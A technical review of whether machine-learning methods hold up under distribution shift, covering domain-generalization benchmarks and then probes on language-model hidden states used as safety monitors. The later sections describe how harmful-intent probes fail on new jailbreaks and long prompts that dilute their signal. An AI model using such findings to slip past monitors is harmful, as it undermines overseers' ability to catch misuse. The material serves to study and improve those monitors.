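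On OfficeHome, Zou and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 86.3% for ERM with a ResNet-50, while DomainBed reports 66.5%. They do not explain the gap, so their gains can't be compared with DomainBed's.

The agents' search is also prone to the best-of-many effect. Autoresearch, for example, keeps any change that raises the validation score, however slightly, and Zou and colleagues removed the option of averaging several seeds within one attempt. If 100 attempts were equally good, the highest validation score would still be 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the mean. The separate test at the end keeps most of this inflation out of the reported gains, but the agent may still have chosen its code largely by luck.

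### A comparison that could decide the matter

The dispute over selection would be easier to settle if researchers froze each method, its search space and its selection rule, then tested the methods on datasets that had influenced none of these choices. Zaveri did this for one rule on two datasets, and he proposes further studies that fix the decision criteria in advance and vary the backbone and the length of training. The calculations above suggest using about 20 or more target domains to detect gains of one point, and stating beforehand how small a difference would count as a tie.

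Total compute would also have to match. Zaveri's two-step rule needed 7,584 training runs to choose its settings, while pooled validation needed 2,688. On SVIRO, pooled validation could have used the same compute to score every setting with nine seeds instead of three. ERM should likewise get any compute that a competing method uses for extra networks or a larger search.

Researchers should also report each method's result with oracle selection beside its result under its own selection rule. If a method trails ERM even with oracle selection, its training objective is weak, at least for that shift. If its lead exceeds the noise only with oracle selection, as IRM's does on the reversed part of Colored MNIST, the objective can produce a robust network, but researchers still need a way to identify that network without target data. A method that keeps its lead on new domains, with equal compute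 and its own selection rule fixed in advance, would be a counterexample to the view that gains come from unequal comparison.

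## Whether the benchmarks contain the shifts they claim to test

A benchmark can test whether a method reduces reliance on a spurious correlation only if that correlation changes between the training and target data. If cows stand on grass in both sets of photographs, a network that recognises grass does well on both, and a method that teaches it to ignore grass won't improve its score. Freezing every method in advance, matching the compute and testing on twenty new domains would not fix this if the correlation held in those domains too.

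Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are meant to test. People have drawn large conclusions from tests that may have this flaw. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that recent benchmark work has challenged the promise that causal modelling makes AI systems robust.

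### The argument from accuracy on the line

Their argument starts from the linear relation that Miller and colleagues found across thousands of models, known as accuracy on the line. It runs as follows:

1. A spurious feature is useful on the training distribution, so a model that uses it has higher ID accuracy than an otherwise identical model that ignores it.
2. If the shift makes the feature harmful, the model that uses it has lower OOD accuracy.
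3. On a benchmark with a harmful shift, some models with higher ID accuracy therefore have lower OOD accuracy, and the models can't all lie close to one rising line.
4. On most popular benchmarks, the models do lie close to a rising line.
5. Those benchmarks therefore lack a shift that makes spurious features harmful, and a model gains nothing on them by dropping such features.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call this kind of benchmark misspecified. It can't test robustness to spurious correlations, though it may still test whether a model works on images from new cameras or in new drawing styles.

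Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work for general readers, describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model would score well on images from another hospital where most diagnosed patients already have tubes, but it would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

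### How much a correlation must weaken

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states that for a test to be useful, the spurious correlation must reverse in the target data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

A simple model with two features shows how weak that is. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a network measures the animal's shape and the greenness of the ground. Shape averages u for cows and −u for camels in all the data. Greenness averages v for cows and −v for camels in training, but v′ and −v′ in the target data. Both measurements have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier on the training data multiplies shape by u and greenness by v and adds the results. Its accuracies are

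$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u^2+v\,v'}{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only shape scores Φ(u) on both. For positive u and v, dropping greenness therefore improves OOD accuracy only if

$$v' < \frac{u\left(\sqrt{u^2+v^2}-u\right)}{v}$$

With u = v = 1, the threshold is 0.41. The correlation has to lose more than half its strength before a classifier does better without it, but it does not have to reverse. The table shows three classifiers that give greenness different weights relative to shape, under three shifts.

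| Weight on greenness | ID (%) | OOD, v′ = 0.7 (%) | OOD, v′ = 0 (%) | OOD, v′ = −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

When v′ is 0.7, greenness is less reliable than in training, yet the classifier that ignores it comes last by more than four points. A benchmark with this shift would make a method that removes the spurious feature look harmful. The classifiers' ranking on ID data reverses when greenness carries no information or usually indicates the wrong class.

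*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of an extreme shift, in which colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases and 2% of test cases. ERM scored close to 99% in training and 14% in the test.

### A gap in the argument

The weak point is the fourth step. Accuracy on the line, as Salaudeen and his co-authors define it, must hold for every possible model f:

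$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here a sets the slope of the line and ε is the largest deviation allowed. But researchers can plot only the models they have trained, and these may all rely on the same spurious feature. Suppose three networks differ in how well they recognise shape, but all use greenness in the way best for the training data. With v = 1 and v′ = 0, they score as follows.

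| Strength of shape, u | ID (%) | OOD (%) | OOD without greenness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 97.7 |

Each of these three networks would do better on the target data without using greenness, by as much as ten points. But their ID and OOD accuracy rise together, so an audit of them would suggest that the benchmark is misspecified. A rising line is therefore good evidence of misspecification only if the plotted models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature, not just in general quality.

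The flat results may have another explanation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) sets out conditions under which a learner can feasibly remove a spurious feature. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly satisfy one of the main conditions because their spurious signals are simple and shift strongly. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many dimensions, so the conditions may not hold there. Under this explanation, a benchmark could contain harmful correlations that current methods cannot remove, and a finding of no gain would be a fair assessment of those methods.

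Showing that a benchmark is misspecified does not restore the published gains, because most of them disappeared on the same benchmarks where researchers had claimed them. It only weakens the inference that a method with no gain on DomainBed has no gain anywhere. Methods may still work on the shifts they were built for, but supporters of that view still need to show gains on data where the spurious feature hurts performance.

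### Real data on which better models do worse

Harmful shifts of this kind occur in real datasets as well as toy problems. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on several real datasets. In those cases, high OOD accuracy sometimes required giving up some ID accuracy, and further gains in ID accuracy could bring smaller OOD gains and eventually OOD losses.

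Most of the fair comparisons choose models by ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues point out that this rule necessarily misses the most robust models if ID and OOD accuracy are inversely related. Pooled validation did well in Zaveri's tests and in DomainBed, perhaps partly because those benchmarks contain few inverse relations. On the reversed part of Colored MNIST, where the relation is strongly inverse, pooled validation missed the robust IRM networks that oracle selection found.

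Recent vision-language models show a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of such models' reliance on misleading cues, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on sets with a growing share of images that contain a spurious correlation. The models were then tested on types of spurious correlation that were not in the training data. As the share grew, both models became more accurate on these new types and less accurate on ordinary images. A benchmark made up only of ordinary images would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

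### Failures hidden in an average

The same dataset can show a rising line overall and an inverse relation in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a procedure called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a fixed size S on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest possible correlation across models:

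$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,(S - \|s\|_1)^2$$

The vector s gives each of the d test examples a weight between 0 and 1, and the second term keeps the total weight close to S. The subset was chosen using some of the models and the correlation was measured on others, to guard against subsets that merely fit the quirks of particular models.

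The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower, with its share of the full OOD set.

| OOD test data | Full size | Largest inverse subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS, one of its four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
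| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| TerraIncognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. On PACS, the correlation had risen to about zero when the subset covered 60% of the sketches. The amount of hidden failure thus varies greatly between benchmarks, and a tie with ERM on PACS is weaker evidence about a method's ability to remove spurious features than a tie on the X-rays would be.

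Several checks support the finding. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so OODSelect does more than collect hard cases. The inverse relation persisted, though its strength changed, when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space did not reproduce the inverse relation.

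The size of the subsets can overstate how many examples are affected, however. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a negative correlation on a subset doesn't mean that better models do worse on most of its examples. If a subset contains 1,000 images on which accuracy falls from 60% to 40% as models improve, and 9,000 that every model gets right, accuracy on all 10,000 falls from 96% to 94%. The correlation across models is strongly negative, but only a tenth of the images cause it. A correlation of −0.3 is also weak, accounting for only 9% of the variation between models.

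Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a task with two classes, a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so accuracy on such images falls as models improve. The near-zero correlation among the most misclassified examples counts against this explanation, because mislabelled images should be common there. But a mixture of wrong labels and hard cases could also produce a correlation near zero. For most of the datasets, nobody yet knows what the selected examples have in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe the selected photographs and got no consistent answers. In their preprint they called the rising line "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the published version they say only that it "can be" one.

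These results still weaken one reading of the work on accuracy on the line, that better ID accuracy is all a developer needs. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether specialised methods do better than ERM on the subsets, so the results support those methods less than they might seem to.

Developers also can't count on unlabelled target data to reveal such failures. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms for predicting a model's OOD accuracy without labels. The algorithms failed on datasets whose subgroups were defined by a strong spurious correlation. Five of them ranked models fairly well when PACS was split by object category, which creates subgroups without such a correlation. Their average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

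### What the pretraining data already contained

A test domain may also be less new than it looks because the network saw similar images in pretraining. Such contamination would mainly cast doubt on the view that robustness comes from data and scale. Large pretrained networks do well on sketches, but this is hardly generalisation to a new domain if their pretraining data contained millions of sketches.

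*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tests whether near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain its robustness. The researchers took training data like CLIP's, removed the images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are, and trained new models on the rest. These models lost no significant accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of matched performance, so near-copies alone can't explain CLIP's advantage.

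But a filter based on similarity to the test images can leave the test domain in the training data. For example, it keeps a sketch of a castle if that sketch resembles a test sketch of a horse less than an ImageNet photograph of a horse does. Such images can matter a great deal. In the controlled CLIP experiment of 2025, varied data that included sketches of other classes nearly doubled accuracy on sketches. This may be why *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reaches a different conclusion from the filtering study. CLIP may need examples of the test images' style without needing near-copies of the images.

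The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to classify sketches, and the larger network is the better choice for that. But it matters for claims about shifts that nobody anticipated, because if the network does better only on styles it has seen before, that is little evidence that it will do better on a style missing from the web.

Contamination also complicates the finding on hidden subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on five of the datasets without further training, and accuracy on the selected subsets rose with ID accuracy, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence that large pretrained models escape the problem. These models were not trained on either half of the data the way the others were, so both halves may be OOD for them. Alternatively, the public datasets may have been in their pretraining data,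 which would make both halves ID.

Smaller benchmarks have a similar problem. When DomainBed holds out the photographs in PACS as the test domain, they are not a new domain for its ResNet-50, which has already trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the standard protocol does not address the information about the test domain that pretrained weights may leak. The conference version recommends training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which needs no class labels, and evaluating on several test domains. The researchers re-ran existing algorithms under these rules and published new leaderboards.

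The leak still matters when every method starts from the same weights, because methods that stay close to those weights, such as MIRO and ERM++, keep more of whatever the weights contain about the test domain. The proposed remedy is only partial. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet removes the labels but keeps the photographs. Training from scratch removes both, but few people would deploy such a network for image recognition, and the methods may rank differently with pretraining.

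### What a better benchmark would need

A benchmark's designers could settle this dispute by showing that models do better on the target without the spurious feature. A direct test is to train two reference networks that differ only in access to that feature and compare them on the target. Colored MNIST passes easily, because a network trained on greyscale images does far better on its target than one trained with ERM on the colored images. Unlike a plot of accuracy on the line, this test does not depend on which other models researchers have trained.

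Designers can run the check only if they know what the feature is and can remove it. They can mask a chest tube in an X-ray, but they can't mask differences between hospitals' slides that a network may detect and no person can see. For such data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change real-world correlations without anyone editing an image. The 55,000 X-rays and the other subsets found by OODSelect are also public, and could serve as separate targets once somebody checks their labels.

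*NICO++* (2023) introduced a benchmark of about 200,000 images and measures two kinds of shift: covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels. It presents high covariate shift and low concept shift as an advantage. That is sensible for testing whether a network recognises a dog in an unfamiliar setting. But when a spurious correlation reverses, the relation between the misleading cue and the label changes. A benchmark built to keep such changes small may therefore leave out the shift that IRM and similar methods address.

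The new benchmarks of 2026 have mostly widened the range of tests. MMDG-Bench, for instance, adds corrupted inputs, missing types of input and measures of trustworthiness, which Dong and colleagues say earlier multimodal evaluations lacked. These additions are useful, but a method can do well on them and still depend on a cue whose correlation with the label reverses.

Benchmarks also need to vary the amount of training data, because a method that looks worthwhile at one training size could look pointless at another. In a version of Colored MNIST used in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ERM trailed a greyscale network by 13 points with 500 training images, and IRM led ERM by 3. With 2,000 images, those gaps shrank to 3 points and 1 point.

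To test the claim about scale, the designers would also need a searchable record of the pretraining data, so that they could remove whole styles as well as near-copies and retrain. If a large network then kept its lead on the removed style, contamination could not explain that lead. If specialised methods beat an equally tuned ERM on a target that has passed the reference check, the earlier ties on DomainBed would reflect limits of the benchmark more than weaknesses in the methods.

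## Whether probes on language-model representations hold up under shift

Doubts about gains under shift also apply to language models, where some proposed safety tools depend on representations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

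$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where h is a hidden state, w and b come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Developers hope to use probes to flag false statements, answers the model has probably got wrong, and requests with harmful intent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to check every conversation might double the running cost. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses hidden states the model has already computed. But users write things that no training set covers, so a probe that works only on text like its training data could score well in testing and then miss real problems.

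### ProbeDrift

Published findings on whether probes generalise conflict, partly because researchers test them in such different ways. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained over 2,000 probes. These probes estimate uncertainty, meaning that they predict how likely the model's answer is to be correct. For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes in five settings, intended to be progressively less like the test data:

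1. The training examples come from the test dataset's own training set (ID).
2. They come from nine other datasets, 200 from each, covering both the same task and a different one (leave-one-out).
3. They come from one other dataset with the same task.
4. They come from several datasets with a different task, such as summaries when the test consists of questions.
5. They come from one dataset with a different task.

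Every training set had 1,800 examples. The main tests used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the six test datasets have short answers, averaging about two words. The other three, which contain biomedical questions and news articles to summarise, have answers averaging 37.5 words.

To grade the answers, Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a program that rates how factually consistent an answer is with a reference answer. They then measured each probe's prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). This involves discarding answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking the average correctness of those that remain. If AUC is the area under the resulting curve, then

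$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}$$

The three areas come from discarding answers in the probe's order, at random, and in the best possible order. A perfect probe scores 1, discarding at random scores 0, and a probe that tends to discard good answers first scores below 0.

In an invented example, a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. A probe ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. If answers are removed one at a time in that order, the share of remaining answers that are right starts at 0.5, then becomes 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.667. The best order would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5. The PRR is the probe's gain over random divided by the best order's gain, or 0.167/0.292 = 0.57.

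The main baseline needs no training. It is the maximum sequence probability (MSP), the probability that the model itself assigned to the answer it gave:

$$\text{MSP} = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the answer's t-th token. The table gives PRR for Llama on short answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network whose input is the average of the answer tokens' hidden states at one layer. Uhead is a small transformer that uses the model's attention patterns and token probabilities. HUQ-SATMD combines MSP with a measure of how far the hidden states are from those seen in training.

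| Method | ID | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MSP (no training) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

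The middle-layer probe scores 0.06 higher than MSP on familiar data but 0.25 lower in the last setting. On Gemma, it scores lower than MSP even on familiar data, 0.58 against 0.64. The settings don't form a strict scale, since this probe did worst after training on another question dataset. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix several factors, including data variety, answer length and task difficulty.

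The only trained method to beat MSP under shift on short answers was HUQ-SATMD, and it did so only on Llama in the leave-one-out setting. That win depended on the model and the grading method. HUQ-SATMD lost to MSP on Gemma in the same setting (0.59 against 0.64), and on Llama when the researchers graded answers by exact match (0.66 against 0.69) or by word overlap with the reference (0.60 against 0.63). Leave-one-out is also the kind of shift the method's inventors had tested it on.

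The main results come from a single random seed and may overstate how well the probes perform. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the test on Llama with five seeds, averaging over three datasets. The middle-layer probe's leave-one-out score was 0.31 instead of 0.36, and its score after training on several datasets from another task was 0.22 instead of 0.30. Performance still declined overall under shift.

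### Long answers and the choice of grader

Neither approach worked on long answers. The middle-layer probe on Llama scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 under shift, while MSP scored −0.01. MSP's failure is unsurprising because a long correct answer can be worded in many ways, so any one wording has a low probability.

These results depend heavily on how answers are graded. In the last setting, the same middle-layer probe kept 51% of its ID score on short answers when Stacey and colleagues graded with AlignScore, and 66% when they used GPT-5 as a judge. They also trained new probes on GPT-5's grades. The table gives PRR on the biomedical questions, the long-answer dataset in this experiment.

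| Grades used in training | Grades used in testing | ID | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A probe trained and tested with the judge's grades looks fairly robust, but the same probe looks useless when AlignScore grades the answers. The two graders evidently mark different long answers as correct, and the probe learns to predict the grades it was trained on. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets and recorded preferences between them, but this small check did not settle which grader is better. On news summaries, the judge's agreement with the researcher's preferences was 0.52 and AlignScore's was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is full agreement,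 but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The check did not cover the biomedical questions.

### Design choices that matter only under shift

Some choices that barely affect in-distribution scores have a large effect under shift. Across both models and three datasets, probes on the middle layer averaged 0.58 in distribution and 0.27 under shift, while probes on the last layer averaged 0.52 and 0.06. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer, instead of using only the last token, made almost no difference in distribution (0.58 against 0.57) but raised the score from 0.09 to 0.25 when the probe was trained on another task. More elaborate probe architectures hardly helped.

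After a shift, a probe trained on the new data can still predict correctness from the hidden states, so they still contain that information, but its encoding changes. On the biomedical questions, a simple linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with correctness when trained on the same dataset, and about −0.07 to −0.09 when trained on other datasets.

Stacey and colleagues used these findings to design a hybrid method that relies less on the probe as the data become less familiar. It gives MSP half the weight for answers closest to the training data, and uses MSP alone once an answer is farther away than half of the training examples. On short answers, the hybrid beat the older hybrid methods in almost every shifted setting. Its main benefit under shift is that it stops using the probe, since it scored exactly the same as MSP in the three settings with the larger shifts.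 In leave-one-out tests, it beat MSP on Llama (0.61 against 0.57) but scored below it on Gemma (0.61 against 0.64).

### Missing baselines in earlier papers

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier work on uncertainty probes and found that no two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets. They report that 54% tested only one kind of shift, 61% omitted a strong supervised baseline and 46% omitted a strong unsupervised one. These percentages are consistent with a denominator of 13, the number of papers in their survey that tested probes under shift. However, in their table, six of those 13 papers (46%) tested one kind of shift and seven tested two.

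More seriously, seven of the 13 papers in the table reported a method that beat every baseline it was compared with under shift, but none of those seven included both a strong supervised baseline (a simple probe on a middle layer) and one based on the model's own token probabilities. The only paper with both did not report such a win. Musgrave and colleagues found a similar problem in metric learning, where new methods looked good partly because they were compared with weak baselines.

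ProbeDrift may itself have disadvantaged some methods. For example, Uhead was designed to check individual claims, but ProbeDrift applies it to whole answers.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for uncertainty probes on seven question datasets. Raw hidden states and attention patterns were among the best inputs on data like the training set, but much of their advantage disappeared under shift. Compressed inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their accuracy. Larger probes generally did worse than linear ones under shift, perhaps because they learned more quirks of the training set.

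In both studies, in-distribution scores were a poor basis for choosing a probe, but the results for token probabilities differed. In ProbeDrift, probes that used only token probabilities scored −0.30 when trained on another task. Srey and colleagues mostly tested transfer among question-answering formats, which may be a milder shift than from summaries to questions. They also found that probes trained on short benchmark answers still gave some useful signal on long factual texts, although performance varied.

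### Probes for truth and harmful intent

Probes that classify statements as true or false can fail more dramatically. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements and tested on negated ones. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is backwards. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but those in layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated ones. Such a probe may have learned whether the things named in a sentence belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

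Training probes on more varied data can help them hold up under shift. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy under shift, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets were robust across tasks. The paper proposes that a model has several truth directions, some specific to one subject and others general. Training a probe on one subject does not favor a general direction over a specific one, which would explain why researchers have reached conflicting conclusions.

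Results for harmful requests conflict as well. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes had over 98% accuracy on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data. The largest drop leaves accuracy near zero, far worse than guessing between two classes, though a badly placed threshold can cause this if most of the test examples belong to one class. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) cite an earlier study that found a smaller drop of 8 to 16 points in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

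### Sparse autoencoders

One proposed remedy is to give the probe better inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from z. In a common version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction and ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. Each entry, called a latent, should ideally stand for one concept that a person can recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe that uses only a few relevant latents might then have less opportunity to learn spurious correlations.

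In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Their baselines were five ordinary methods trained on hidden states, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

They measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, first without SAE probes and then with them, and compared the test scores of the two winners. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. Validation scores are unreliable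 when data are mislabelled, so in that case they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and again found no benefit.

To test probes under distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues used eight datasets with altered test examples, such as sentences in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. They then looked for the cause on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room", yet one of the probe's eight latents responded to materials for scientific experiments. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

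In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for harmful intent. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested the probes on new datasets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes using about 20 SAE latents did well on data like the training set but clearly worse on the new data.

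The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden states. On familiar test data, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original hidden states, and on new data they scored 0.048 lower. The SAE therefore discards information that matters mainly under shift. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap on new data only to 0.039. The researchers decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

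Smith and colleagues' near-perfect linear probe and the collapse in *False Sense of Security* came from different tests, so the two results may not conflict. Smith and colleagues included other jailbreaks in training and removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, so their probes had fewer misleading cues to learn.

SAEs helped with this cleaning. Smith and colleagues noticed a latent for question marks and realised that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing such problems helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without SAEs, by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

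Another defence of SAE probes is that they can use information spread over a long prompt. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and others in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology because they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not consistently beat an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

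Better SAEs might also change the result. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), a new training objective substantially improved SAE probes on shifted data, but probes on the raw hidden states still did better. SAEs seem to have much room for improvement. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), they recovered only 9% of the true features. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers who ran the 113-dataset study consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, but distinguish this from believing that current ones work well.

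### Probes that held up in 2026

The most practical success comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One likely cause is that harmless tokens dilute the signal from a harmful passage, as happens in a probe that averages its scores over all tokens. In an invented example, 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. A 40-token prompt averages 2 and triggers the probe, while a 10,000-token prompt with the same harmful passage averages about −0.99 and does not.

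Their MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so a short harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Longer prompts also create more chances of a false alarm, so they tested long harmless prompts too. The new designs handled long prompts without being trained on them. Such training would have cost more than ten times as much. Their best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But the probes also needed varied training data to do well across other shifts, and multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained only partly solved.

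*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a probe that beat the model's own confidence, the kind of baseline that won in ProbeDrift. The probe detects when a model mixes up which item in a text belongs with which. The researchers trained it once and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. It beat the baseline on all six models under each change, with an average advantage of 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, it stayed ahead on five of the six. These shifts are narrow, however, because the task never changed.

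David and Fomin, who work for a security company, improved probes for malicious requests by adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify the request, then applying the probe at the end of that instruction. They used 13 datasets, training on some and testing on others. The instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, whose probe was already close to the maximum.

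They also tested what produced the gain. On Llama, an instruction to classify the request as "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to either, added 3.6 points, almost as much as an instruction to classify it as "malicious" or "benign". An irrelevant sentence about the ocean added nothing on Llama but 1.3 points on Gemma. Part of Gemma's gain may therefore come from adding any text at all, which a comparison with only the unmodified probe would not have shown.

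### How this compares with vision

Several findings from vision also hold for probes. Simple baselines do well when researchers include them, and published gains often came from comparisons that left out a strong baseline. Methods also work best on the shift they were built for, as MultiMax does on long prompts. Varied training data helps truth probes and misuse probes, as it helped image and video classifiers.

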